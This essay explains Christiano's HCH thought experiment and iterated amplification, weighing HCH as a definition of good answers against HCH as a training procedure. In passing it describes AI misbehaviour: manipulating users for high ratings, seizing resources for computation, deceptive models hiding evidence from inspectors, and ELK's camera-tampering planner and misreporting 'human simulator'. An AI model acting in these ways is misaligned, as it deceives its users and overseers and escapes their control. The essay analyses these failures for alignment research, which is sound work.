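# HCH: a definition of good behaviour, or a procedure that has to run?

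## What HCH is and how much of it anyone would run

HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people want. In it, a person answers a question while able to consult copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, introduced it in January 2016 in a short post, *Humans Consulting HCH*, as his most precise account of a person's "enlightened judgment".

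A developer can train a machine-learning system on a task if someone can demonstrate the task or judge how well the system did it, as people can with labelling photographs or driving a car. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks where they can't. One person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge it, and the results may take years to arrive. Developers then tend to fall back on an easily collected measure, such as how satisfied users report being, and a system trained hard to raise that measure may learn to manipulate its users into giving high ratings. For such tasks, HCH suggests another standard, the answer a person would give with an enormous amount of help from themselves.

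### The definition

Christiano's post describes a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if Hugh had the machine. Write H for the person, together with the time limit and the tools that each copy has. Then for any question q:

HCH(q) = H's answer to q when H may consult HCH.

HCH appears on both sides of the equation, so expanding it gives a tree. One copy of H is at the top with q, the copies he consults are below him, and the copies they consult are below them. In a comment on the post, Rafael Harth observes that this is a family of schemes, one for each combination of person and thinking time. For example, a physicist given an hour and a lawyer given a day produce different trees.

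The definition doesn't specify how H should use his copies, and some approaches fail. If H passes every question on unchanged, he creates an infinite tower of copies in which nobody does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, describes an approach that works, in which H answers what he can and splits up whatever is too complicated for him. Given a mathematical conjecture, he may see that he could prove it from three lemmas and ask a different copy to prove each one. The copy who receives the first lemma may need three smaller lemmas in turn, and a copy further down may find one he can prove directly. The copies then pass their proofs back up. Vaniver also notes that this is wasteful, since copies in distant branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing of each other.

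Decomposition means splitting a question into smaller ones whose answers combine into an answer to the original. Christiano gives a small example of a single step. H has twenty seconds to find out whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water, and he has a weak question-answerer that replies "I don't know" when he asks it outright. So he asks how solubility is measured, and learns that it is the amount of a substance that dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. He then asks how much salt and how much sugar dissolve in a litre, in two separate questions, and gets 360 grams and 2 kilograms. H answers that sugar is about six times more soluble. He chose the three questions, saw that two of the answers were in comparable units, and did the division himself, so a good part of the thinking lies in the splitting and recombining.

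In the plain version of HCH, each copy answers only one question, and messages pass only up and down the tree. In strong HCH, copies persist and can take further questions, and their messages can contain pointers to other copies or to stored material too large for any one copy to read. Christiano later used "HCH" to mean the strong version.

### Amplification, distillation and the loop

The salt-and-sugar step is an instance of amplification, which means using many calls to a weaker question-answerer to build a better but slower one. Decomposition is the best-known way to amplify, but H could also ask the helper for a hint before he starts, or give it more time to answer. Every answer from an amplified system takes H's time and several calls. Distillation avoids this by training a fast model to give the answers that the slow system would give.

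Iterated amplification is the training method that alternates the two. Let Amp(M) be the slow system that consists of H with a model M to consult, so that

Amp(M)(q) = H's answer to q when H may consult M.

Training starts with a model M(0) whose answers are useless, and each new model M(n+1) learns to imitate Amp(M(n)). H gets no help from M(0), so M(1) learns to answer as H would alone, which is a tree with one level. M(2) learns to answer as H would with M(1) to consult. This is equivalent to H consulting copies of an unaided H, which is a tree with two levels. If training is perfect, each further round adds a level, so M(n) gives the answers of a tree n levels deep.

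In one toy task from the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the model works up from easy questions to harder ones. It is given a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to work out where a given item ends up after k shuffles, for k up to 63. H, here a short hand-written program in place of a person, splits a question about 40 shuffles into two questions about 20. H can work out two or three shuffles without the model, so the model learns those first. Questions about four to seven shuffles then come within reach, since H can build their answers from ones the model can now give, and the range keeps doubling until the model can handle up to 63 shuffles. H splits questions by the same rule throughout, so the progress comes from the model getting better at answering the pieces.

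Repeating amplification forever leads to a fixed point, a question-answerer that H cannot improve on by consulting it. In the notation above, a fixed point is any F with F = Amp(F), and HCH satisfies this equation by definition. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes HCH as the limit of iterated amplification when the model learns by imitation. If every chain of subquestions for a question ends after, say, six levels, M(6) already gives HCH's answer, and further rounds don't change it.

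If chains of questions do not end, the equation may have many solutions. A commenter on Christiano's post imagined a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer again, which would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition does not single out one HCH in such cases, and said that someone would have to rule out the bad solutions. So the claim that HCH is easy to specify precisely holds if every chain of questions ends, but otherwise the definition needs an extra condition.

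Perfect training would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time, as Hubinger says in a footnote. Real models make mistakes, which pass up the tree along with the knowledge. In the shuffling task, H and the model together were slightly less accurate at each depth than the model alone was one depth lower, because one correct answer above needs several correct answers below. If H needed ten answers and each were right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all ten would be right only about 90 per cent of the time. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020), an explainer that prints Christiano's comments alongside the text, gives the general condition that a round is worth running only if amplification adds more ability than distillation loses. In his comments, Christiano says he expects the iteration to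 run in parallel with ordinary training, rather than in separate rounds, and to take exactly as long. The numbering M(1), M(2), M(3) is a convenience for reasoning about it.

### What has to run

Nobody proposes to run the tree. It would need more copies of one person than there could ever be, and as Harth points out, time would have to stop for each person while the copies below finished their work. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train a model on the tree, because a model learns from examples or scores and the tree will never produce any.

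Christiano's post already offered a way around this problem. For a prediction algorithm P, he defined HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ, and he warned that this is very different from P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH itself, P would have to predict the output of the whole tree, and nobody could check whether the prediction was right. A variant text of *Humans Consulting HCH* similarly says that conventional methods cannot train a system on the scores HCH would assign, because people cannot give feedback on those scores. But anyone can find out what a person says after consulting today's model by letting the person consult it. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions than a direct prediction of HCH, but accepted this because a developer could build HCHᴾ.

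Iterated amplification runs this one layer, a person above and a model below, during training. Christiano and colleagues run four processes at once. In the first, H answers sample questions with the model's help, and the software records every subquestion and final answer. The second trains an imitator of H on those records, so that H need not be present for every question. In the third, the imitator takes H's place and produces a large stock of questions and answers with the model's help. The fourth trains the model on that stock, which includes only the questions and their final answers, not the subquestions, so the model may find its own way from one to the other. Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally will, and count this as an advantage, because solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole.

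Distilled models do not think like a tree of people, and no system thinks like a full HCH at any point in the process. Zhu (2018), in *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, identifies the belief that they do as a very common misunderstanding. The closest resemblance comes during amplification, when copies of the current model work on different parts of one question. Christiano had no major disagreement with Zhu's account. The layer also remains if the method of distillation changes. Developers can have H score the model's answers instead of writing answers for it to copy, and H then consults the model to help him judge its answers rather than write his own.

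Once training is over, the model can answer in a single call, but its users may still choose to decompose a hard task by having the model split it among further copies of itself. Present-day coding agents do this routinely. Simon Willison describes agents that pass parts of a job to subagents, each of which starts with a fresh context and so saves space in the parent's limited context. He finds this significantly faster when the job involves several files that do not depend on one another. Decomposing tasks this way is compatible with any method of training. A developer could train a model by iterated amplification and never decompose again, or could add subagents to a model whose training involved no decomposition.

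Some arithmetic shows how far apart these things are. Suppose that each person has one day and may ask ten questions of the level below, and that the tree stops after ten levels. (These figures come from the discussion under the original post, where Christiano guessed that such a tree might get from no calculus to general relativity.) There is one person at the top, then ten, then a hundred, and a billion at the bottom:

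1 + 10 + 100 + … + 1,000,000,000 = 1,111,111,111 person-days.

That is about 1.11 billion days of work, or some 3 million person-years, for a single answer. The bottom level accounts for ninety per cent of it, and an eleventh level would add ten billion days.

One layer takes one person-day and ten calls to the model. Depth comes from further training, so going from ten levels to eleven takes one more round of the same kind of work, whereas it would multiply the work in the tree by ten. A model needs more than one question to learn from. In the toy experiments, the program that stood in for H had to be called between 6,000 and 24,000 times per task, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need many more calls. But even if each of 24,000 calls took a person a full day, the total would be about 66 person-years, and the resulting model could answer any number of questions. A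 single answer from the tree would take more than forty thousand times as much work. Amplification also took only roughly twice as much computation per question as ordinary training on known correct answers, since the software had to generate its own targets.

After deployment, users can choose how much computation to use on decomposition. If a model answers every question and each call above the bottom level asks ten subquestions, two levels take 11 calls and three levels take 111.

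The human's part in the one layer can shrink further. Hubinger notes that the model itself can play H for a fixed share of the questions, or more often where it is confident, with much the same result. But the layer must still bring some improvement, because the model learns from H-with-helpers only if H-with-helpers does better than the model alone. The improvement may be small, and Christiano and colleagues would be content with ten copies that together do 10 per cent better than one. If the copies didn't help at all, the model would have nothing new to learn, however good the imagined tree's answers might be.

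Some people who write about HCH treat the tree as a definition of good answers, which a model may come to approximate by any means. Others treat it as a guide to a procedure that people and models actually carry out, one layer at a time. The two groups can agree on every figure above and still disagree about whether decomposition has to work in practice, on the hard questions people want answered, or only in principle.

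## The view that HCH only has to define good answers

A definition can settle which answer is right without giving anyone a way to find it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog essay on how to give AI systems human values, gives the example of the number of primes below 2^(2^100). This is one definite number, though nobody will ever count that far. The known laws of how primes thin out still give an estimate that is off by far less than one part in a billion. On the first reading of HCH, the tree is also definite, and nobody has to run it. HCH(q) is whatever the copy at the top would write down, and a model does well if its answers match, however it arrives at them.

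### A goal set by a computation nobody runs

The essay uses the primes to explain a proposal that Christiano made almost four years before HCH. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to state exactly an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI's designers describe a process of reflection, and the AI is to value whatever the process would arrive at, so the designers don't have to write down the values themselves. Christiano's process begins with a mathematical model of one person's brain in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power. There the person can think for as long as they like, make their surroundings pleasant, and create a community of colleagues to work with. They can also simulate the AI and watch it reason. At the end the process returns a single number, and the AI's goal is to make that number as high as possible.

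The AI doesn't have to run any of this. When Christiano presented the idea on the forum LessWrong in a short post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a commenter pointed out that an AI told to follow the output of some program only needs to reason about what the output is likely to be. Christiano proposed the detour because he thought people who face a possible catastrophe should put their effort into surviving it and leave what philosophy they can to someone "on a more relaxed schedule". He claimed that this was, to his knowledge, the first precise goal that was "not terrible", meaning that an AI could pursue it without restrictions and not obviously cause a disaster, but he did not think anyone should build an AI with this goal. Because the goal was precise, critics could also state their objections concretely.

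One commenter quickly objected, comparing the brain model to a kidnap victim who has to spend the rest of his life in a box working on a single moral question, and who might go mad or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that unlimited computing power would let the person build a much better life than that, but he worried that the person would soon realise they were in a hypothetical situation and might then change their mind about how much hypothetical people matter. Somebody else noted that the person's first choices about their surroundings could alter their character, and therefore every later choice.

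*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that the modeller has to make choices even earlier, when deciding what to include in the brain model. Hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But the capacity to go hungry is also part of what makes people care about the suffering of others, which is a reason to include it. Each such decision looks technical but is a moral one, and the question of what is right becomes a question of how long to run the simulation.

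HCH avoids some of these problems. Each copy of H works for an hour or a day, in ordinary surroundings, and then stops, so nobody has to spend centuries alone or design a world to live in. But all the long thinking has to be split into many short sessions, and somebody still has to choose the person and the time limit.

### Considered judgment and enlightened judgment

Christiano had already moved from centuries to days in *Implementing our considered judgment*. A person receives a question as a computer file and has a few days to write an answer. They may run programs, do experiments, talk to friends and call a function J, which answers any question at once. R[J] is the function that gives this person's answers when they can call J. R[J] ought to be at least as good as J, since the person can draw on all of J. If J = R[J], another few days of thought would not change any of J's answers,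 and Christiano says J reflects the person's considered judgment. J = R[J] is the same equation as F = Amp(F), which HCH satisfies.

His clearest example is chess. To decide whether White wins from some position, the person lists White's moves and asks J whether White wins after each one, with Black to play. If J says yes for any of them, White wins. The person can recognise a checkmate without help. By induction, the person's considered judgment is right about every position, as long as they take care with games that can loop. Nobody could carry this out, because the tree of possible games is far too big for any computer, but the definition still determines an answer. Chess programs in effect approximate that answer at each move. They look ahead a limited distance, estimate who would win from there, and play better than any human.

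For messier questions, Christiano's hope rests on what the person could do with so much help. They could compare every pair of candidate answers, search for flaws in an argument line by line, or ask J which method to use before starting. He admits this might not be enough. A four-year-old's considered judgment about political economy would probably be no better than the child's first reaction, and an adult with only a few seconds per question would do no better. Christiano thinks an adult with a few days is different in kind, because adults think to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the reply. He finds this fairly clear for mathematical questions but sees only a good chance that it holds elsewhere. If he is wrong, a wiser person might regard our considered judgment as we regard the child's.

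By January 2016, considered judgment had become the "enlightened judgment" that HCH is meant to specify, though Christiano said the specification had plenty of problems. His post gives good support to the definition reading because it uses HCH as a standard for judging the systems people might build. Christiano hopes that the versions someone could build would be aligned with the person's enlightened judgment, for example "as evaluated by HCH". An argument can use a standard of this kind without anyone ever running it.

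Later that year he gave a similar motive for amplification. He thought defining the goals of powerful AI systems was a key bottleneck, and that amplification was the most plausible way to overcome it. He saw problems with the alternatives. A system that imitates people can't improve on their abilities, and one that does whatever looks good to people can't improve on their judgment. A simple goal such as keeping a bridge standing leaves out most of what people care about. Good consequences over several decades might work as a philosophical definition of success, he wrote, but would be of little practical use in machine learning, where training needs feedback. With amplification, nobody has to define a good policy from scratch, because the fixed point of the repeated step supplies the definition. This motive fits both readings, since the purpose was to define a goal, but a developer could carry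 out each step of the definition.

As a philosophical abstraction, HCH should capture what people already think about enlightened judgment while staying as simple as possible. For instance, such a judgment should draw on many perspectives and change only when new information comes in. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition is a similar idea, defined as what people would want if they had all the facts, had time to weigh every option and understood their own biases. That definition doesn't explain how to build a system that would find this out, whereas HCH provides a structure that such a system could approximate.

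That structure can go wrong even when H is a good person. Suppose H cares above all about doing good, and somebody asks HCH to compare two brands of printer. With so much thinking available, a copy of H might reply with a cure for a disease because he thinks it is worth more to the asker than any fact about printers. Most people would expect an enlightened judgment to address the question about printers. H could adopt a rule of always answering the question he is given, but the quality of the definition would then depend on every copy of H in the tree following that rule.

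If HCH does define good answers, though, most of what makes the tree absurd to run no longer matters. It may need a billion people, or prove the same lemma a thousand times, because nobody has to run it. The copies in it answer exactly as H would, so a badly trained helper can't introduce errors. A model meant to give the tree's answers may use any method that works, including methods no person could follow, so asking for HCH's answers need not make it slower or less capable than competing models. All of this depends on finding some way to direct a model toward those answers.

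### Predicting a tree and predicting a person

Christiano's warning that HCHᴾ is "totally different" from P's prediction of HCH comes down to what the prediction algorithm P has to get right:

P's prediction of HCH: P(q) ≈ HCH(q)

HCHᴾ: P(q) ≈ H's answer to q when H may consult P

Suppose q is "Does this 300-page proof contain a mistake?", H has an hour, and P is good enough at mathematics to find a mistake on page 212.

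If P's job is to predict HCH, it estimates what the copy at the top of the tree would write. A tree with enough copies to check every line would probably find the mistake, so P's best prediction is "yes, on page 212". Neither P nor any person has split the proof into parts. Only the imagined copies in HCH's definition need to be able to split it, since otherwise HCH would not find the mistake.

In HCHᴾ, P has to predict what a real H would write after an hour of consulting P. If H can see how to check the proof in stretches of ten pages, he asks about each stretch, and P's answers lead him to the mistake on page 212. But if only someone who holds the whole argument in mind can see the mistake, and H can't find a way to divide the argument, he writes "I can't tell". P's most accurate prediction is then also "I can't tell", even though P could have found the mistake. Asking P the original question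 directly doesn't help H, because P would answer with the same prediction.

So HCHᴾ needs decomposition, or some other form of amplification, that works when a person actually does it, whereas P's prediction of HCH doesn't. If P misjudges one stretch of the proof and H relies on it, H's final answer is wrong, and in HCHᴾ P should predict that wrong answer. A prediction of HCH need not include this mistake, because the copies of H in the definition never consulted P. This is why Christiano expected HCHᴾ to predict less well. He noted that it can never be more capable than P, and his intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

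Christiano drew the same contrast for systems that use a reinforcement-learning algorithm A, which searches for the output that earns the most reward. In max-HCHᴬ, A looks for the output that a person would score highest after consulting max-HCHᴬ. In a second version, which can't be trained, A looks for the output that HCH itself would score highest. Christiano thought the second version much more likely to yield good actions. He was also more hopeful about the capability of max-HCHᴬ than about that of HCHᴾ, probably because in max-HCHᴬ H only has to recognise a good answer, while A has to find it. But an output chosen for its high score may persuade H without being right, a problem Christiano had already seen with brute-force search in *Implementing our considered judgment*.

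Even HCHᴾ is an ideal, since reaching it would take infinitely many training runs, as Rafael Harth notes under Christiano's post. But a developer can carry out the first run and then the second, while predicting HCH directly has no such first step. A model meant to give HCH's answers directly would therefore have to reason from the definition, or learn from questions for which people can work out HCH's answer and generalize to the others.

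### Reasoning from the definition

Without running HCH, people can say with confidence that, given a sensible H, it would not recommend torturing anyone and would get long multiplication right. A model that reasons as well as they do could reach the same conclusions. Christiano relied on this argument in 2012. An AI with the goal he proposed couldn't calculate the number it was meant to maximize, but it could form well-founded beliefs about which actions would raise that number, and avoid anything that people already suspect would be bad.

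This works well for some questions. If P can predict that HCH would answer a mathematical question correctly, its best prediction of HCH's answer is the true answer, which it can find by any method, without modelling any copy of H. Moral and political questions are harder because HCH's answer depends on who H is and on how his views would develop over millions of short sessions. For these questions, P needs a good model of people in circumstances that nobody has ever been in.

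A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* showed that an exact definition may still be useless to a reasoner. Christiano's definition identifies the brain using data from brain scans. The commenter's example replaces that data with a cryptographic hash, a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and adds an instruction to search through all possible data until something matches the code. This hardly changes the goal mathematically, and people who know where the data came from can still easily tell that torture would count as bad under it. But an AI that has only the formula and cannot break the code has no way to reach that conclusion, even if it is very intelligent.

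Christiano replied that the AI could use the models people have of one another, or just ask people. The commenter doubted that an AI could use either before it had a workable model of a human, and doubted that it could build such a model from scan data with its initial computing power.

That doubt is weaker for a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing. Such a model already has a great deal of information about how people answer questions, and a developer can describe HCH to it in English. But having the definition still isn't enough, because the model also has to connect it with what it has learned about actual people. That knowledge helps less the further the imagined situation is from ordinary life.

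Christiano later accepted that an AI able to gain power might be unable to reason about his 2012 definition. He also noted that the definition relied on hypothetical people who were very unlike real ones and might reach different conclusions. In a newer version, people living in the real world under an AI's protection gradually delegate decisions to their own future, and the goal depends on predictions about them that a capable AI should be able to make fairly easily. This version is less exact than he wanted in 2012, but its goal is one that an AI could reason about. A critic pointed out that the chain of delegation might still lead to people in improbable futures, whom the AI has had no need to learn about. Christiano replied that the people in the chain should be as close as possible to those who will really exist.

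Two further objections from the 2012 discussion also apply to HCH. The first is that an AI may take over everything within reach to get computing power. In principle it doesn't need to run the computation, but it may learn so little by reasoning about it that it tries to run it anyway. This is mainly a danger for an AI that acts in the world to maximise a number, and less of a danger for a model that has a fixed amount of computation in which to answer a question.

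In the second, the person inside the computation thinks about the AI outside it, while the AI reasons about the person. The AI's behaviour might then push the person towards choosing a goal that is easy to satisfy. Another commenter answered that the person's program should take no input from the AI and should not simulate it, at least until the people inside understand the risk. In HCH, every copy of H would have to follow this additional rule.

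### When the definition has several solutions

A model that reasons from the definition needs it to specify exactly one thing. The equation J = R[J] always has a solution if J may answer at random with fixed probabilities. This follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that a continuous map from a suitable bounded region to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. The theorem applies because questions and answers are files of at most a gigabyte, so there are finitely many of each. For example, suppose H answers a yes-or-no question by asking HCH the same question and saying the opposite. No definite answer satisfies the equation, but if HCH says yes with probability p, then p = 1 − p, so p is one half.

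An equation of this kind can have more than one solution. Suppose two chess positions each lead only to the other. When H is asked who wins from one, he asks about the other and repeats the answer. J could then say that White wins from both positions or that Black wins from both, and either pair of answers would satisfy the equation, even though the game is a draw.

The "universal answer" that brainwashes its readers into repeating it is a much worse case. Christiano had already considered it in *Implementing our considered judgment*, where he called it a virus V. He thought such an extreme outcome unlikely, because some questions are so easy that H would answer them without consulting anyone, and because V may not exist. But he thought a milder version, in which bad answers spread through a network of related questions, becomes more plausible once H uses brute-force searches or questions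 that depend on one another in a circle. His first remedy was for H to check his own reasoning, since he can examine every step in as much detail as he likes. This works if checking removes more errors than it introduces, which depends on how reliable H is.

The other remedy is to allow only questions whose chains end. One way to guarantee this is to give the top copy a budget and require him to give each helper a smaller one. Reflective oracles offer a mathematical model of this idea. A reflective oracle answers questions about what programs output, including programs that consult the oracle itself. A bounded one limits each program's running time and the size of the tree of calls. Without such limits, these oracles have the same problem as HCH, which is that more than one answer can be consistent. For example, if a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1, then outputs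 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no, either answer would be correct. With shrinking budgets, HCH has one solution for a given H, but "HCH's answer" is defined only once the budget is specified.

HCH could instead be defined by starting from an unaided H, adding one level at a time, and taking the answer the tree settles on, if it settles on one. The looping chess positions settle on "I don't know", because the copy at the bottom says it and every copy above repeats it. But if H always says the opposite of his helper, the answer switches between yes and no with every added level.

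The commenter who raised the "universal answer", cousin_it, also asked whether an approximation to HCH would find the right one. Christiano said that he wouldn't count on a method "magically finding the answer". For HCHᴾ, at least, there is some reason to expect the wrong one. If H's answer depends on P's prediction, several predictions may each come true once P has made them. Training rewards P for accuracy, so it favours the predictions that make H easiest to predict. A person who reads V and always responds with V is very easy to predict. A direct prediction of HCH doesn't have this fault, because P's output can't change what the imagined tree would answer. In that respect the definition reading is safer, provided somebody has first made sure that the definition has only one solution and that it isn't V.

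### Learning from questions that people can check

We can find HCH's answer to some questions. If H can answer a question confidently in his hour, the rest of the tree would add nothing, so H's answer is HCH's answer. A developer could also pay people to act out small trees. If everyone has an hour and asks ten subquestions, a four-level tree takes 1,111 hours of work, and a thousand such trees would take one person about 555 years at 2,000 hours a year. A developer could therefore collect plenty of examples from shallow trees and a few from slightly deeper ones, but none for the deep questions that people wanted HCH to answer.

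The training questions also have to resemble the questions that people will later ask. *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a predictor trained on random files. Almost every training question is gibberish, so the predictor could be right 99.999 per cent of the time and still get every meaningful question wrong. To fix this, Christiano has the predictor generate its own training questions by predicting what a person would ask it while answering another question, so that it trains on the kind of question it has to answer. The predictor answers alone 99 per cent of the time, and the other 1 per cent trigger a training step in which a person works on a question with its help. Christiano thus defines considered judgment as an ideal and, in the same post, approximates it by having a person consult a machine, as in HCHᴾ.

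If the training questions are of the right kind but need only shallow trees, they don't determine how a model will answer questions that need deeper ones. Suppose every training question needs at most three levels. Then a three-level tree and HCH's infinite tree give the same answers to all of them, so a model that imitates the three-level tree makes no mistakes in training. Whether the model learns HCH or the smaller tree depends on which is easier for it to learn.

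A model trained on three-level trees may learn a rule that works at any depth, because a cut-off at three levels is arbitrary and the rule without it may be simpler. A child who has learned to add three-digit numbers can usually add ten-digit numbers too. In mathematics, where a proof can be checked line by line, the model may learn to answer correctly at every depth because correctness is the simplest description of what the examples have in common. But the small tree takes much less computation to imitate, so training that rewards quick answers may favour imitating it. On questions about history or ethics, the model may instead learn to give answers that sound right to a person who has thought about them for an hour, since the examples may have that in common too.

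An experimenter can test this by training a model only on easy questions and then checking its answers to hard ones. She needs the correct answers to grade it, so she can only run the test in fields where people or computers have already found them. A good result would be encouraging for other fields but would not show that the method works there, because fields with known answers tend to be those where it is easiest to tell a correct answer from one that only sounds correct.

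The best-known account of how this can go wrong is the Alignment Research Center's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planner uses the model to find actions after which everything looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras, so the footage looks fine whatever has happened. The model's internal workings may contain the information that the cameras no longer show the truth, and the problem is to extract it. In the usual illustration, the cameras film a diamond, and developers train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on simple situations in which people can tell.

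*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes two reporters that such training might produce. It represents what the predictor has learned and what a person understands as two networks, each made of variables that influence one another with certain probabilities. One reporter, the direct translator, finds the fact about the diamond in the predictor's network and puts it into the person's terms. The other, the human simulator, takes only the footage from the predictor and works out what a person who saw it would conclude. People draw the right conclusion in the training situations, so both reporters get full marks. When a thief has fooled the cameras, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, but the simulator reports that it is safe.

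Researchers have tried to change the training so that it favours the translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. A simulator's answers should vary less, because they depend only on what a person could see. The counterexample is a simulator that randomises its answers. Suppose that a person who saw the footage would be 80 per cent sure that the diamond was there. The simulator outputs "there" in 80 per cent of such cases and "gone" in the others, using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers. Its answers now vary with the internal state but carry no information about the diamond. Where a simulator is much simpler and faster than a translator, this version is too, so training may still favour it.

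HCH is by definition what people would say, so on this reading a human simulator that perfectly simulated the whole tree would be a complete success, even where the tree was wrong. The failure to worry about is a model that simulates too little of the tree. It would give the answer H would give alone, or with a few helpers, even though a larger tree would have changed his mind. Its answers would also tend to look right to the developers, who have about as much time and help as the people it simulates.

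Whether HCH would notice that a thief has fooled the cameras depends partly on what each copy of H can see. If every copy sees only the footage, adding more copies may not help. If the copies can also inspect the predictor's internal workings, a large enough tree of them might work out what one person would miss, unless the predictor contains knowledge that no such inquiry would produce. The definition reading requires HCH to be right about such cases, and the model to have learned HCH from examples in which one person was enough.

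More examples from shallow trees would not remove the ambiguity, because a three-level tree and a full one give the same answers on all of them. A four-level example can distinguish the two, and the easiest way to get one is to let H consult a model that has already learned the three-level tree. Experiments by Christiano and colleagues in 2018 extended a model's range in roughly this way. But H can only produce the new example if he can use the model's help to answer a question that the model can't yet answer, which usually means splitting the question into smaller ones.

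## The view that decomposition has to work during training

On the second reading, HCH is a guide to something people do, and it is useful only to the extent that they can split questions in practice. The case for this reading is that a model learns from examples or scores, and the imagined tree provides neither. A developer who had settled exactly which answers count as good would still need one or the other to train a model.

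Ajeya Cotra's guest post on Christiano's method, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018), uses the Go program AlphaGo Zero as its main analogy. The program amplifies a neural network by consulting it many times in a slow search for each move, then distils the search by training the network to predict the moves that the search chose. The rules of Go decide who won, so a bad search loses games. But iterated amplification has no such outside check. Christiano and colleagues say that the only notion of a good answer lies in how H chooses to combine the answers to his subquestions.

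In their example, H compares two designs for a city's public transport. Evidence about how such designs turn out takes ten years to arrive, so H asks which routes and groups of users each design would serve well, what it would cost and what might go wrong, and then decides how much each of these matters. His decomposition both defines the task and makes it easier. If he never asks about the disruption during construction, nothing outside H and the model will correct the omission.

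A defender of the definition reading can reply that a model may generalize from questions people can check to hard ones. If decomposition succeeds, nobody has to rely on that generalization, because H and his helpers answer the hard question itself and the model can learn from their answer.

### The induction

Cotra's post gives the conditions for an argument by induction, in which a first case holds and each case carries over to the next. Call a model trustworthy if it tries to do what H would want and has no harmful aims of its own. Each round then has to do two things:

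Amplification: if M(n) is trustworthy, Amp(M(n)) is more capable than M(n) and still trustworthy.

Distillation: if Amp(M(n)) is trustworthy, M(n+1) keeps most of the gain and is still trustworthy.

The first case is easy, because M(0) is useless and H answers alone.

Amplification adds capability only if decomposition works in practice. H has to break a question that M(n) would get wrong into questions that it gets right, and then combine those answers into an answer to the original question. In Cotra's example, H is a personal assistant who has one copy of the model find a time for the client's team meetings, another choose the client's lunch and a third balance the client's budget. With their results, he makes better decisions than he could alone. The example assumes that the first model already works almost as well as a person. A commenter thought this misleading and cited a discussion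 in which Christiano said he would probably correct it. A weaker model can only handle smaller tasks, so early in training H has to split his work much more finely than the assistant in the example does.

Amplification also has to preserve trust, and decomposition can fail to do this even if it adds capability. Every copy of the model may do its own piece as H would want, yet the combined result may be something he would never have approved. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* objects that "preserve alignment" is not a valid concept. It also notes that informal accounts often have each new model take on more important or more general tasks than the last. A model that has been reliable about lunch orders may not be reliable about a pension fund, so trustworthiness can't be a single property that passes unchanged from one model to the next. The induction needs the narrower claim that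 M(n) is trustworthy on the questions H actually sends it. H then has to keep his questions to M(n) within that range, and the combined system has to be trustworthy on questions outside it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) makes a similar point about analysing neural networks. A single neuron can't be deceptive, but checking a network one neuron at a time doesn't show that the network is honest, because deception would lie in how the neurons interact. The pieces have to be harmless and also unable to coordinate towards a bad outcome. Subquestions differ from neurons in that H reads the answers and decides what to do with them, so he may notice a bad combination, but only if it is visible in the few answers he reads.

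Distillation trains the model only on questions and final answers, without the splitting in between, but it still depends on the decomposition in two ways. First, Christiano and colleagues point out that the training questions have to cover the subquestions H will ask as well as the questions people care about. The designer therefore needs a good idea of how H will split questions. Second, someone has to check that the new model has not acquired aims of its own. In one of the schemes Hubinger describes, H does this with the model's help, using tools for inspecting a network's internal workings. H then has to split up another hard question, whether the model is deceiving us, and a deceptive model might try to hide the evidence.

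All this has to keep working in every round, because the induction stops if H reaches a level where he can't find a useful way to split a problem. Cotra lists as a separate condition that at least some people can keep applying amplification until they reach any level of capability. In her version, a person above some threshold of general ability could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve, given enough time, memory and similarly able assistants. Her post cites no research on this assumption, though she says that Ought, a non-profit, was gathering evidence.

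Christiano had made two claims much like the two lines above, one for each half of a round. He said that neither was formal yet and that they might not be possible to formalize completely. He also warned that a small probability of failure could grow exponentially as the induction proceeds.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues ran the first experiments with the full loop on five puzzles, including the shuffling task, that were small enough for a program to grade. In each puzzle, the model is given a large body of facts, such as a map of 64 points and the one-way links between them, and answers questions about it. In all five, H is a hand-written program that can look up only one fact at a time.

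| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated shuffles | Where is an item after k shuffles? | Ask about half as many shuffles, twice | 7,000 |
| Chained definitions | What is the value of x, if x depends on y and z? | Ask for y and for z, then look up the result | 6,000 |
| Open patterns | What do the values of all matching strings add up to? | Fill the first open position with 0, then with 1, and add | 10,000 |
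| Labels in a forest | Which label belongs to the group of points that contains x? | Ask for a point on the way to the label, then ask about that point | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from x to y? | Ask for the first step, then for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The researchers compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which received the correct answer to every training question. The amplified runs were trained without those answers, on targets that the learned imitator of H produced by working with the current model. The only information guaranteed to be true was single facts that H could look up, such as whether a link runs from one point to another. The amplified runs still learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown.

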